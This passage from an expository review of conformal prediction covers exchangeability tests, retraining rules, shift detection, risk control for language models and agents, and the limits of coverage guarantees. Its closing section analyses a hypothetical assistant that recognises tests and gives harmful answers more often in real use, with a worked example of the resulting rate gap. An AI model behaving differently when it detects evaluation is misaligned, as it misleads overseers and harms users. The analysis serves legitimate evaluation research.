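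Other methods discard less. Saha and Ramdas (2023), in *Testing exchangeability by pairwise betting*, bet on observations in pairs, and the user may stop only after a complete pair. Ramdas and colleagues keep all the data and play a separate game against every possible p. They count only the capital from the worst game, which they call an *e-process*. They used it to test whether rainy days in North London are exchangeable, and clearly rejected the hypothesis with data from 4,404 days, 59% of which had rain. According to *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022), this approach seems at least as powerful in experiments as conformal p-values if the data have a known, discrete set of values. Conformal p-values work for any kind of data, and Ramdas and colleagues consider them particularly powerful for detecting a change in a sequence.

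### Deciding when to retrain

Vovk and colleagues use test martingales to decide when a model needs retraining. In one experiment, they trained models on 1,000 white wines to predict their quality. They then ran the Simple Jumper on 1,000 more white wines followed by 1,000 red ones. The table shows how many red wines the Simple Jumper processed before its capital reached 100, across 1,000 repetitions.

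| Score | Model | Median delay | Middle half of delays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed error | neural network | 55 | 44 to 72 |
| Signed error | random forest | 70 | 56 to 87 |
| Absolute error | random forest | 222 | 131 to 538 |
| Absolute error | support vector regression | 720 | 300 to no alarm |
| Distance to the nearest training wine | none | 29 | 26 to 32 |

The signed error is the actual quality minus the predicted quality. The absolute error discards the sign, so it can't distinguish ratings that are consistently too high from ones that are consistently too low, and this made the test much slower to raise an alarm. The distance score was fastest and needs no labels, but it would also have raised an alarm if the model had predicted the red wines perfectly. Vovk and colleagues point out that error-based scores don't detect a covariate shift that the model handles well, which they consider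 right because the model then needs no retraining.

Under their retraining rule, the user divides the training data into three parts. For each part, the user trains a model on the other two and runs a martingale on the held-out part and then on the stream of new cases. The user retrains when two of the three martingales reach a capital of 100. If the data are exchangeable, each martingale reaches 100 with probability at most 1%, so at least two do with probability at most 1.5%.

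This rule becomes less sensitive the longer the data stay exchangeable, because the bettor slowly loses money. In simulations with a million exchangeable cases, the median capital of the Simple Jumper fell to 10⁻¹⁷²⁰, a loss of about 0.4% per case. At that rate, about 2% of the stake is left after 1,000 cases, and the capital must then grow roughly 5,000-fold to reach 100. Two older procedures solve this by measuring recent growth. *CUSUM* divides the current capital by its lowest earlier value, and the *Shiryaev–Roberts* procedure adds up the ratios of the current capital to all earlier values.

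Vovk (2019), in *Testing randomness*, separates results that limit the probability of a false alarm, such as Ville's inequality, from results that limit how often false alarms occur. The two procedures for recent growth have the second type of guarantee. The user should expect a false alarm eventually, but the average waiting time for it is at least c cases if the alarm threshold is c. The waiting time varies a lot. When Vovk and colleagues simulated the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure with a threshold of one million, the average was 1.1 million cases, but a quarter of the false alarms came within 320,000.

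A user who can retrain at any time can therefore set c to the model's intended lifespan and retrain at each alarm. If retraining needs planning, Vovk and colleagues suggest fixing a date and bringing it forward only on strong evidence. For a planned lifespan of a million cases, they combine the rule of two capitals out of three with a CUSUM threshold of 400,000, and the total probability of a false alarm is at most 3%. They also recommend adding new cases in shuffled batches, so that irrelevant patterns in the order of arrival don't set off the alarm.

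### What the tests can miss

A test that detects no violation doesn't confirm that the data are exchangeable. Ramdas and colleagues give the example of a coin that has a 0.1 chance of heads on the first toss and 0.2 on all later ones. The sequence is not exchangeable, but the first toss alone provides far too little information to show it. Exchangeability can also be violated in so many ways that no test can detect them all. *Exchangeability Tests*, a documentation page for the conformal prediction library MAPIE, therefore recommends running several tests that are sensitive to different violations.

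Coverage for the next case depends on whether that case is exchangeable with the earlier ones, and no test on the earlier cases can establish this. A test can detect a change only after the change has produced data. In the wine experiment, a typical alarm came after the model had rated dozens of red wines. If labels arrive months late, as the hospital's diagnoses do, any alarm that needs labels is delayed by the same amount.

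Monitoring errors on a sample reduces the cost of labels. MAPIE describes a method that calculates an upper limit for the error rate on reference data and a lower limit for the error rate in production, where the user might label some cases each month. It raises an alert only if the lower limit exceeds the upper limit by more than a chosen tolerance. Unlike a test of exchangeability, this method ignores harmless changes.

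The check can still need many labels. Suppose the prediction sets missed 10% of 1,000 reference cases and now miss 20% of a production sample. With Hoeffding's inequality, a simple general bound, a total false alarm probability of 5% and no tolerance, the upper limit for the reference miss rate is 14.3%. With 200 production labels, the lower limit for the production miss rate is 10.4%, so a single check raises no alert even though the miss rate has doubled. Detecting the change takes about 570 production labels, or fewer with a sharper bound.

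Unlabelled inputs are easier to get than labelled data, but some changes don't affect them, such as the earlier change in how the firm labels refund requests. In *CP-POL + PPI*, Ngnie considers labels absent from the calibration data, such as a disease that is new to a hospital. If patients with the new disease have the same scans as patients with a familiar one, and the mix of scans stays the same, no test on the scans can do better than guessing. Ngnie proves that detecting new labels from inputs alone is impossible without assumptions about how labels and inputs are related.

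### A case study from the COVID-19 pandemic

Tests on inputs can also raise alarms without indicating how much harm the shift does. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (Lee, 2026) studies eight tasks from a supply-chain database. In each task, a model predicts one field of a sales record, such as the payment terms. The training data are from before February 2020, the validation data from February to July 2020, and the test data from later.

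Lee used LightGBM, a method that builds a sequence of decision trees, and adaptive prediction sets with 90% target coverage. Lee calibrated on half of the validation data, at least 35,737 cases per task, so chance variation in the threshold was negligible. Lee trained 50 models per task with different random seeds. The table gives their average coverage and the share of total feature importance that belongs to the most important input.

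| Field to predict | Possible labels | Validation coverage | Test coverage | Share of the top input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales group | 459 | 83.6% | 12.4% | 47% |
| Payment terms | 137 | 90.8% | 13.7% | 54% |
| Shipping condition | 45 | 93.5% | 21.8% | 51% |
| Shipping point | 69 | 91.2% | 72.7% | 49% |
| Plant | 35 | 92.0% | 81.4% | 24% |
| Delivery terms, per item | 13 | 95.0% | 83.7% | 29% |
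| Delivery terms, per order | 13 | 95.5% | 87.0% | 24% |
| Sales office | 25 | 99.9% | 99.9% | 43% |

Validation coverage was near or above the target for nearly all tasks, but test coverage ranged from 12% to almost 100%. Coverage also differed widely between seeds, which the averages don't show. For sales groups, half of the models had test coverage of 0.5% or less, while for shipping points half had at least 89.9%.

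Lee then applied three standard shift detectors. Maximum mean discrepancy compares two samples using a measure of similarity between cases. The classifier two-sample test trains a classifier to distinguish old cases from new ones. The population stability index, common in credit scoring, measures how much the share of cases in each bin has changed. All three detected a shift on all eight tasks, and the classifier was more than 99.9% accurate. But the rank correlation between the detectors' results and the loss of coverage was at most 0.19, so they could not distinguish shifts that severely reduced coverage from harmless ones.

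Shifts were easy to detect in this test. Lee counted any stability index above 0.002 as a shift, while the conventional threshold is 0.1. Some inputs were document numbers, which are almost all new in later records, so a classifier could distinguish the periods by those alone. Still, better detectors of this kind would hardly solve the problem, because they compare only the inputs, and the loss of coverage also depends on the model. When Lee replaced LightGBM with CatBoost, a similar method, the loss of coverage on shipping conditions fell from 71.6 percentage points to 1.1, while on shipping points it rose from 18.5 to 61.8.

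Other warning signs were misleading too. On the three worst tasks, the models became more confident after the shift, which Lee interprets as confident mistakes. But their accuracy rose on all three, by 1 to 12 points. Part of the lost coverage may therefore come from the score, which can exclude correct answers when the model's confidence is very high. In the version Lee used, a correct top label with probability 0.98 scores 0.98, so if the threshold is 0.95, the set is empty and counts as a miss.

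Lee proposes the share of the top input as a warning sign that needs no test data. Its rank correlation with coverage loss was 0.83 across the original eight tasks and 0.85 across 16 tasks from nine fields. This is promising but far from established. Lee chose the 40% warning threshold after looking at the original eight tasks, four of the eight added tasks had no real shift, and the correlation was weak for random forests (0.30) and neural networks (0.43). The sales office model exceeded the threshold but lost no coverage.

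Repairs were also only partly successful. Adaptive conformal inference recovered 48 to 72 percentage points of coverage on the three worst tasks, but its prediction sets for sales groups contained 74% to 89% of the 459 labels. Retraining every quarter raised coverage by about 19 points for shipping conditions in a single run, but only from 0% to 2.2% for sales groups.

### Auditing a sample of deployed cases

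A user who can label some deployed cases can measure a shift's effect on the predictions directly instead of inferring it from the inputs. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (Zhou, Fathony and colleagues, 2026) keeps the old model and uses a small labelled sample from the new population to learn where that model fails. The method randomly splits the sample into two parts.

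1. On the first part, the user records whether the old model's top answer was right for each case.
2. The user trains a second classifier, the *audit model*, to predict this from the input and from signals such as the old model's confidence.
3. The user corrects the old model's probabilities with the audit model's estimates.
4. The user calibrates on the second part in the ordinary way.

Suppose messages are either complaints or questions, and the old model gives one message a 0.95 probability of being a complaint. If the audit model estimates that the old model is correct on 60% of such messages, the corrected probabilities are 0.6 for "complaint" and 0.4 for "question". With these probabilities, the message is scored as hard to classify, and its prediction set is more likely to contain both labels.

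Calibrating the old model directly on the new sample would guarantee the same marginal coverage. The audit model is meant to distribute coverage better between cases that the old model handles well and cases that it does not. Zhou and colleagues report substantially higher conditional coverage than existing methods achieve, and a trade-off between coverage on hard cases and the size of the prediction sets.

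A second version guarantees coverage in groups that the audit model defines, such as cases where it puts the old model's chance of being right at 70% or less. It uses the method of Gibbs, Cherian and Candès for overlapping groups. If the user wants the guarantee for cases where the *true* chance is 70% or less, errors in the audit model weaken it. Coverage can fall by up to (1 + α) times the share of cases put in the wrong group, divided by the share that truly belong to the group. For example, if α = 0.1, 20% of cases truly belong to the group and 2% of all cases are misplaced, the guarantee falls from 90% to 79%.

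The method needs no assumption about how the old and new populations differ, but the labelled sample must still be exchangeable with the cases that follow it. In Zhou and colleagues' fraud detection example, fraudsters keep changing their tactics, so the firm has to keep drawing and labelling new samples. Part of each sample also goes into training the audit model, which leaves fewer cases for calibration.

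## Conformal guarantees for language models and agents

A classifier picks from a fixed list of labels, so the conformal method can score every label and keep those at or below the threshold. A language model that answers in free text can produce far too many texts to score each one, and several differently worded answers or summaries may be correct.

To get around this, researchers can have the model write a few options and treat the task as multiple choice. They can also sample answers until the set probably contains a good one, or keep the model's single answer and calibrate how cautious the system is with it.

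### Sampling until a good answer is likely

According to *Uncertainty-Aware Large Language Models*, by Ashby, Nguyen and Luo, Victor Quach and colleagues developed the first conformal method for free text. The method, conformal language modelling, builds a set of answers to each question.

1. Sample an answer from the model.
2. Discard it if its quality score, such as the model's own probability for it, is too low, or if it nearly repeats an answer already in the set.
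3. Stop if the set is likely enough to contain an acceptable answer. Otherwise, go back to step 1.

To set the three limits, for quality, similarity and stopping, the user tries many combinations on calibration questions and counts how often the set contains no acceptable answer. Suppose the user tolerates a failure rate of 30%, and a combination fails on 45 of 200 questions. If its true failure rate were 30%, it would fail on 45 or fewer only about 1% of the time, which is good evidence that the true rate is below 30%. Since trying many combinations makes a lucky result more likely, the user has to demand stronger evidence from each one. Among the combinations that pass, the user chooses the one with the best trade-off between small sets and few samples.

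The guarantee is only as good as the definition of "acceptable", which in the experiments was an automatic comparison. The model must also produce good answers reasonably often. If no combination passes, the method abstains on every question, even easy ones. A later method, generative prediction sets, instead predicts how many samples the model will need to produce an acceptable answer to each question, and calibrates that number.

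### Conformal risk control

*Conformal risk control* replaces the yes-or-no definition of a miss with any bounded loss that the user chooses, such as the share of important facts missing from a summary. This suits the many uses of language models that need neither a set of answers nor a yes-or-no miss. Nguyen and colleagues describe the method as a step towards decision making.

The method, from Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, calibrates a single setting λ, where larger values make the system more cautious. Let Lᵢ(λ) be the loss on calibration case i at setting λ, and let B be the largest possible loss. The rule picks the smallest λ for which

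(L₁(λ) + … + Lₙ(λ) + B) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

The expected loss on a new case is at most α if the cases are exchangeable, no case's loss rises as λ grows, and the most cautious setting has a loss of at most α on every case. Angelopoulos and colleagues note in their textbook that this expectation, like marginal coverage, is taken over the draw of both the calibration data and the test point.

Suppose a customer message can have several topics, and the system lists every topic with a probability of at least 1 − λ. The loss is the share of the message's true topics that the list omits, so the maximum loss, B, is 1. With 99 calibration messages and α = 0.1, the losses can total at most 9.

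| λ | Sum of the 99 losses | (Sum + 1) / 100 | Allowed at α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 13.5 | 0.145 | no |
| 0.85 | 9.6 | 0.106 | no |
| 0.90 | 8.2 | 0.092 | yes |

At λ = 0.85, the average calibration loss is below 0.1, but the rule also counts the new message as a complete miss, so it moves on to 0.90. Counting the new message this way has the same purpose as the "+1" in ordinary conformal prediction. If the loss is 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise, the rule gives the same threshold as ordinary conformal prediction. For the nine scores of the message classifier and α = 0.2, it allows one score above λ, so λ is 0.55.

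The proof is also similar to the one for coverage.

1. Suppose we knew the new case's losses. We could then find λ′, the smallest setting at which the average loss over all n + 1 cases is at most α.
2. The rule assumes the worst possible loss for the new case, so the λ it picks is at least as large as λ′.
3. The order of the cases doesn't affect λ′, and the new case is equally likely to be any of the n + 1. Its expected loss at λ′ is therefore their average, which is at most α.
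4. Moving from λ′ to the larger λ can't increase the loss.

For i.i.d. cases, under a mild continuity condition, the expected loss is also at least α − 2B/(n+1), which is 0.08 in the example.

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues tested the rule on images of gut polyps, where the loss was the share of a polyp's pixels that the system failed to mark. With 1,000 calibration images, 781 test images and α = 0.1, the loss averaged 0.0987 over 1,000 random splits, with a standard deviation of 0.0114. The guarantee held, but it limits only the average loss, so a system that missed one polyp in ten entirely and marked all the others perfectly would also meet it.

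### Losses that can rise

Some natural losses can rise as the system becomes more cautious. Suppose a system gives 100 answers with confidence above 0.8, and 8 are wrong. If it gives only the 20 answers with confidence above 0.9, and 3 of those are wrong, its error rate rises from 8% to 15%. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues show that without the monotonicity condition, the rule's expected loss can come arbitrarily close to the maximum B. A simple fix is to replace the loss at each setting with the highest loss at that or any more cautious setting. This restores the guarantee, but makes the system far too cautious unless the loss was already nearly monotone.

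*Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) drops the monotonicity condition and instead requires the rule for choosing the setting to be stable. Roughly, if leaving out one case raises the average loss by at most β compared with using every case, the user can aim for α − β and keep the expected loss below α.

For arbitrary bounded losses, the guarantee is considerably weaker. Angelopoulos's *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) proves a bound for i.i.d. cases when the user picks from a finite grid of settings, one of which always has zero loss. With 101 settings, the expected loss may exceed α by up to 0.075 with 1,000 calibration cases and by at most 0.008 with 100,000. The excess grows only logarithmically with the number of settings, and the paper proves that for this selection rule the rate can't generally be improved without further assumptions.

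### Removing doubtful claims

A long answer often mixes true and false claims. If each of 20 claims is true with probability 0.99, independently of the others, all 20 are true only 82% of the time. Christopher Mohri and Tatsunori Hashimoto proposed removing doubtful claims until the remaining ones are all correct with a chosen probability.

1. Split each answer into separate claims, and give each claim a confidence value, such as how often the model repeats it when it answers the question again.
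2. For each calibration question, have somebody mark every claim as true or false. The score is the highest confidence of any false claim, or zero if there are none.
3. Find the threshold from these scores with the ordinary conformal rule.
4. In a new answer, remove every claim whose confidence is at or below the threshold.

The probability that the remaining text contains no false claim is then at least 1 − α. If the nine scores from the message classifier were of this kind, the threshold at α = 0.2 would be 0.55. In an answer with four claims scored 0.95, 0.70, 0.50 and 0.30, the first two would remain. At α = 0.1, the threshold would be 0.80 and only the first would remain.

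Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method with GPT-4 on biographies, factual questions and mathematics problems. They reported that it guaranteed 80% to 90% correctness while keeping most of the original text. An empty text counts as correct, so the guarantee is of little use unless the user also knows how much text remains. In mathematics, removing a doubtful step can leave later steps unsupported. Ashby and colleagues list a later method that uses a graph of the dependencies between steps.

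Here the exchangeable unit is a question together with its whole answer. Claims within an answer may depend on one another in any way, because each answer contributes only one score. An expert labels the claims, or a program does so by comparing them with a reference text. The guarantee applies to these labels, so if the checker overlooks a false claim in 5% of the filtered answers, a 90% guarantee may mean that only 85% of the answers are free of false claims.

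The guarantee is also an average over questions, so a filter may work well for biographies of famous people and badly for obscure ones. John Cherian, Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès address this with their earlier method for coverage in chosen groups. Meeting a strict guarantee on a hard question can mean deleting nearly every claim, so they let the level vary with the question. One answer might have a stated 90% chance of being free of errors and another 60%. Within each chosen group, the share of answers without errors should match the average stated level. They also train the confidence values so that the filter keeps more claims. According to Ashby and colleagues, their experiments used GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4o on medical questions and Wikipedia biographies.

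### Declining to answer

A system can also withhold an answer. Yasin Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues had a model answer each question several times and judge how well its answers agreed. The system answers only if the agreement exceeds a threshold λ. The loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right answer or an abstention. Raising λ can only turn answers into abstentions, so it never increases the loss, and conformal risk control applies.

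With 199 calibration questions and α = 0.05, the rule picks the lowest λ at which the system gives at most nine wrong answers, since (9 + 1)/200 = 0.05. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues tested their method with Gemini Pro on TriviaQA, which has short answers, and Temporal Sequences, which has longer ones. They reported that it kept the rate of wrong answers within the chosen limit. Compared with methods based on the model's probabilities, it abstained much less often on the longer answers and about as often on the short ones.

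The exchangeable unit is a question with its sampled answers, and the labels come from reference answers. Labeling a free-text answer requires deciding whether it matches the reference. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues used an automatic similarity measure to decide this and proposed a conformal method for setting its threshold.

A 5% limit on wrong answers applies to all questions, including those the system declines. If the system answers only 20% of questions, and 5% of all questions get a wrong answer, a quarter of its answers are wrong.

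Most users would rather limit the error rate among the answers given, but that rate can rise with λ, as in the earlier example. Angelopoulos analyzes this problem separately and gets a much smaller bound on the excess than for arbitrary losses. The bound depends on K, the largest number of places the cutoff moves in the confidence ranking when one case is left out. If the expected value of K is 5, with 999 calibration cases and a target error rate of 10%, the excess is at most 2 × 0.9 × 5/1,000, or 0.9 percentage points. This excess is a share of all questions, so if a system answers half of them, the error rate among its answers could be up to 11.8%. K tends to be small if the model's confidence ranks its answers well, and the user can estimate K by resampling the calibration data.

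### Robots that ask for help

Allen Ren and co-authors applied conformal prediction to robots that use a language model to choose their next action. They turned this open-ended choice into a multiple-choice question. The language model writes a few candidate actions, adds "an option not listed here", and gives each option a probability. Calibration turns these probabilities into a prediction set. If the set contains one action, the robot performs it. Otherwise, it asks a person to choose.

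In one of the paper's examples, a user asks the robot to put the bowl in the microwave when there are two bowls, one plastic and one metal. Suppose the calibrated threshold keeps options with a probability of at least 0.25. If the model gives the plastic bowl 0.55 and the metal bowl 0.33, both options remain and the robot asks which bowl to use. If the user had said "the plastic bowl" and the model gave it 0.93, the robot would go ahead without asking.

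Each exchangeable unit combines a scene, an instruction and the user's intention. A person who knows that intention labels the correct option. With 90% coverage, the robot picks the right action at least 90% of the time, provided that the person it asks answers correctly. The guarantee does not cover whether the robot then carries out the action successfully.

A robot that always asked for help would always choose correctly, so the rate of requests matters as much as the success rate. The best score here is the one that most often leaves a single option, which may differ from the one that gives the smallest sets on average. Ashby and colleagues' method, SOCOP, aims directly for single-option sets. On multiple-choice questions at 95% coverage, it had the lowest share of sets with more than one answer among the methods they could compare on this measure.

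Ren and co-authors tested their method with two versions of Google's PaLM 2 and with GPT-3.5. Many later robotics studies also report success and help rates, but Ashby and colleagues note that the test scenarios are commonly designed for the particular study. This makes it hard to tell which method needs less help to reach the same success rate.

### The state of the field

Ashby and colleagues found no relevant papers from before 2023, and the number of publications doubled between 2024 and 2025. The 106 papers they found tested 224 models on 197 data sets. Of these models, 81% were open-source, and none came from Anthropic. Many methods that need no access to a model's probabilities have been tested only on GPT-3.5 and similarly old systems. The size of the prediction sets and the number of deleted claims depend on the model, so these results are a poor guide to how useful the methods would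 be with current models.

They found that methods that only compare a model's answers had lower coverage error and smaller prediction sets on average than methods that use its internal probabilities, most clearly for free text. They had expected the opposite, and suggest that agreement between answers may reflect correctness more directly than word-by-word probabilities, which are often poorly calibrated. This is plausible, but the comparison combines results from papers with different models, data splits and calibration sizes, so the evidence is only suggestive.

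Exchangeability gets less attention than it needs. The main difficulty is that users' future prompts may differ from the calibration prompts. Ashby and colleagues call exchangeability a mathematical approximation because language is sequential, but the order of words within a text doesn't violate it, since the cases are whole prompts. Wang, Wang and colleagues write in *SConU* that existing methods often fail to notice prompts that violate exchangeability, which leaves the miss rate without a limit. Another method in the review, DS-CP, converts prompts into numerical summaries of their meaning and gives more weight to calibration prompts that resemble the new ones. Its guarantee would depend on how well those summaries capture what makes a prompt hard.

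### From single steps to whole tasks

An agent uses a language model to carry out a task over many steps, such as searching for a document, editing a file and running a program. Each step depends on the earlier ones, and a single bad step can make the task fail. If the prediction set at each step contains the right action with probability 0.9, the probability that all the sets in a task contain the right action depends on how the misses are distributed across tasks.

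| Steps in the task | All misses fall on different tasks, as far as possible | Steps are independent | All misses fall on the same tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80% | 81% | 90% |
| 5 | 50% | 59% | 90% |
| 10 | 0% | 35% | 90% |
| 50 | 0% | 0.5% | 90% |

For a task of ten steps, a per-step guarantee of 90% is compatible with any whole-task coverage from 0% to 90%. Requiring 99% at each step would guarantee 90% over all ten, however the errors at different steps depend on each other, but the prediction sets would be much larger.

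Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, also show that an agent's stated confidence can be calibrated at every step without being calibrated for the whole task. In their experiments with four models and up to 50 steps, errors at different steps were correlated, so multiplying the step probabilities is not a safe way to estimate the chance of success.

They also found that the agents' stated confidence did not consistently beat a simple baseline that uses only the step number. Averaging over all steps could hide miscalibration. Suppose an agent is always 70% confident, and is right 80% of the time early in a task and 60% of the time later. With equally many early and late checks, it looks perfectly calibrated overall but is overconfident late in the task, when its mistakes have had time to build up. Lin and colleagues therefore recommend measuring calibration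 separately at several points along a task. Checking only at the end is also too late to prevent a harmful action.

### Calibrating on whole tasks

Dependence between steps does not invalidate the guarantee if each calibration case is a whole task. Ren and co-authors score a multi-step task by its worst step, where the right action got the lowest probability. If the right actions in a three-step task had probabilities of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.8, and the score is one minus the probability, the task scores 0.6. A threshold calibrated on many such tasks gives sets that contain the right action at every step with probability at least 1 − α.

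*Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (Cherenson and Panagou, 2026) applies the same idea to teams of robots. In one example, five robots track a target, and at least four must keep their errors within a limit for the whole mission. If the robots' largest errors are 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 and 1.4 metres, the mission's score is 0.5, since four robots stayed within that distance. The robots may influence one another in any way during a mission, but the missions must be i.i.d.

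Whole-task calibration takes far more work per case. A thousand steps from 20 tasks provide only 20 scores, fewer than the 22 needed to guarantee 90% coverage with 90% confidence. Somebody must also judge every step of each calibration task, or at least the task's outcome. For an agent that works for hours on a problem, this judging may be the most laborious part of the method.

### Actions that change later cases

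An agent's actions also affect the situations it faces next. If it deletes a file in step 3, it has to work without that file in step 4. Calibration data from tasks that went well may therefore not resemble the situations the agent creates.

Robots that ask for help avoid this problem within a task. Suppose a person made sure the robot took the right action at every step during calibration. In use, as long as the sets contain the right action, the robot either performs it or learns it from the person it asks, so the task takes the same course as it would have during calibration. The course can change only after a set misses the right action, and such a task is already counted as a failure in the miss rate. An agent that never asks for help does not have this protection.

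The threshold itself can also change the agent's behaviour. If a team of robots keeps a larger safety distance because calibration showed that its position estimates were poor, the robots take different routes and encounter different errors, so the old scores no longer describe their behaviour. Cherenson and Panagou recalibrate after each batch of missions run with the current margin. The new margin is the threshold from that batch plus an upper bound on how much the change in margin could raise any mission's score. With a threshold of 0.50 metres and a bound of 0.08 metres, the new margin is 0.58 metres. The bound follows from assumptions about the robots' dynamics, which engineers can often justify. Deriving one for a language model that browses the web would be much harder, and the density-ratio weights for feedback are similarly hard to obtain if nobody knows how the environment responds.

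Coverage can fail when a model's scores change, even if the questions stay the same. Hu and Su (2026), in *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction*, found that coverage calibrated at 90% on models answering alone fell to about 74% when the models saw other agents agree on a wrong answer.

The score depends on everything the model reads, which for an agent includes its instructions, its earlier steps, the documents it retrieves and messages from other agents. A change in any of these can shift the scores without a covariate shift in the questions or a change in their correct answers. Weights based on the questions would then leave the threshold unchanged.

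Calibration cases should therefore include the same context the model will have in use. If a developer calibrates an assistant on questions alone and then adds a search tool or longer instructions, the old threshold may be too low or too high, and the developer needs new calibration data even if users keep asking the same questions. Updating the underlying model has the same effect, and a company that uses another firm's model may not know when it is updated.

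## What a guarantee certifies about a deployed system

A developer who calibrates a system at 90% coverage can prove a coverage guarantee for its prediction sets, but customers, patients and regulators usually want to know how often the system will do harm in use. Inferring that from the guarantee requires four premises that the theorem does not establish.

1. The cases that the system meets in use are exchangeable with the calibration cases.
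2. The labels record the harm that people care about.
3. The model, and everything around it that affects the scores, stays as it was during calibration.
4. The average error rate is the quantity that matters.

If all four are true, the system causes the harm at a rate of at most α. Any one of them can be false while the other three are true.

### Which cases count as alike

The Washington Post's election-night model is a good test of the first premise because its builders had to decide openly which cases to treat as alike. Stanford News' *Stanford statisticians and Washington Post data scientists build more honest prediction models* (2021) calls it the first real-world application of conformalized quantile regression. Its cases are counties. Those that have finished counting provide the calibration data, and the rest are the test points.

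The finished counties are not a random sample. Early counts usually come from small communities with more in-person voting and rarely reflect the final result. The order in which votes are reported also matters within counties. *One Shift, Two Shifts, Red Shift, Blue Shift* (Curiel, Stewart and Williams, 2021) reports that late-arriving results in 2020 favoured Joe Biden more than those reported soon after the polls closed.

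Lenny Bronner of the Post and John Cherian, then a doctoral student at Stanford, therefore added the assumption that demographically similar counties would change in the same way from 2016. Their model measured the change in each county that had finished counting and used it to predict the change in similar counties. If one suburban county moved 4 points towards Biden, for example, the model would predict about the same movement in similar suburbs that were still counting. The model relied less on this assumption as more counties finished.

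Vote changes since 2016 are more plausibly exchangeable than raw votes, but demographic similarity may not be enough to make them exchangeable. In the county experiment by Barber and colleagues described earlier, coverage was still 6 to 8 points below the target after similar counties were given more weight. Their model was different from the Post's, so the result casts doubt on the assumption but doesn't measure the coverage of the Post's ranges.

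Those ranges did well in the cases people remember. For several days the model favoured Biden in Wisconsin, Michigan and Pennsylvania, and he won all three. According to Stanford News, the builders also tested the model on every presidential election since 1992 and found that its predictions closely matched the results. However, the article does not report what share of results fell inside the ranges, which a coverage claim needs.

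One election could hardly settle whether a forecast's intervals have their stated coverage. *Comparing election outcomes to our forecast and to the previous election* (2020), a blog post about a different forecast of the same election, reports that most states fell inside that forecast's 95% intervals. All 50 would have if Biden had done slightly better, and many would have fallen outside if he had done slightly worse. If hits and misses in different states have a correlation of 0.5, then 50 intervals contain about as much information about coverage as two independent ones.

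Most viewers also cared about states, while the conformal step worked on counties. *Election modeling in 2024*, a conference poster by Cherian, Bronner and Candès, describes a 2021 version that combined the county ranges using a Gaussian model in which all counties were equally correlated. The width of a state's range depends heavily on that correlation. Suppose a state has 100 counties of equal size, and each county's prediction has a typical error of 3 points. If the errors are independent, the typical error for the state is 0.3 points. If their correlation is 0.5, it is 2.1 points, so the state's range should be about seven times as wide. The county guarantee is not enough to determine which figure is right.

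In their poster, Cherian and colleagues acknowledge that prediction errors change from one election to the next, and they call the earlier model unstable. For the 2024 design, they assume that if the prediction rule were fitted to all of the night's data, the remaining county errors would be independent, though some kinds of county could have larger errors than others. They then build state ranges by resampling. They made the poster before election night, so it contains no results.

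The best reply to these doubts is that the Washington Post could check part of its assumption during the count. Its published code, *elex-live-model*, has an option that takes the places that have reported so far and calculates how wrong they would have been as a guide to an earlier election. This can show whether those places were unrepresentative in that election, but it would miss anything new, such as a pandemic that moves one party's voters to postal ballots.

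The evidence needed also depends on what the ranges are for. Axios' *The Washington Post won't predict the election outcome* (2020) quotes the Post's senior politics editor, who wanted readers to know how much uncertainty remained. Ranges with roughly 80% coverage might be good enough for that, but a newsroom that used them to declare winners would need much stronger evidence.

### What the labels measure

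Coverage counts every miss equally, so if fewer than 5% of patients are having a heart attack, diagnostic sets with 95% coverage could leave out "heart attack" for all of them.

A commenter on one of Jessica Hullman's blog posts about conformal prediction points out that even when heartburn is the more probable diagnosis, the best advice may be to go to hospital, because one mistake would be much worse than the other. His other example compares two people on probation. One has a 10% chance of committing a violent crime and an 80% chance of committing a non-violent one, while the other's chances are 20% and 5%. If a violent crime counts as five times as bad as a non-violent one, the first person's expected harm is 1.3 and the second's is 1.05. If it counts as ten times as bad, the figures are 1.8 and 2.05, so the second person's is higher. A prediction set doesn't include the probabilities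 or the relative harms, so it can't settle which person needs closer supervision.

The user can partly account for the different harms of mistakes during calibration. Separate thresholds for each label would guarantee that "heart attack" is in the prediction set for at least 95% of heart attacks, and conformal risk control can use a loss that counts some mistakes more than others. Both methods require someone to decide beforehand which harms count and by how much.

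The labels may also be wrong. If a hospital's records contain the wrong diagnosis in 2% of cases, sets that cover the recorded diagnosis 90% of the time are guaranteed to cover the true one only 88% of the time. This matters little at α = 0.1, but at α = 0.001 the labelling errors are twenty times as common as the misses the user is willing to accept.

### A system that does not stay as it was

A firm can recalibrate after it updates the model, changes its instructions or connects a new tool, but two other kinds of change are harder to deal with.

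Acting on the predictions can break exchangeability. Ben Recht, a computer scientist at Berkeley, argues that people often want prediction sets for decisions that will change the data. Suppose a hospital refers every patient with a large prediction set to a specialist and confirms diagnoses only for those patients. Next year's calibration data will then contain only hard cases. The sets for easy patients will become larger than necessary, more patients will go to the specialist, and the data will not show that the referrals caused this. The hospital can prevent this by also confirming the diagnoses of a random sample of the patients it did not refer.

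The other arises if a system can tell a test from real use. Calibration questions drawn from the same pool as real requests may still look like a test, perhaps because the file system is simulated or the user never replies. Suppose an assistant detects a test in 90% of test runs and wrongly detects one in 20% of real uses. Suppose also that it gives a harmful answer 0.1% of the time when it detects a test and 5% of the time otherwise.

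| | Detects a test | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Test runs | 90% | 0.59% |
| Real use | 20% | 4.02% |

The rate in real use is almost seven times the rate in testing. The difference of 3.43 percentage points is the product of how well the assistant distinguishes the two settings (0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7) and how much its behaviour changes (4.9 points). If either is zero, the two rates are equal, so an assistant that recognises every test but behaves the same way regardless is harmless in this respect.

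When a system reacts to being tested, its scores are not exchangeable, because swapping a test run with a real use changes their distribution. Barber and colleagues wrote their bound on lost coverage for data that drift or depend on one another, so applying it to such a system is an inference from their theorem. The inference seems safe, because the theorem makes no assumption about why the swap changes the distribution.

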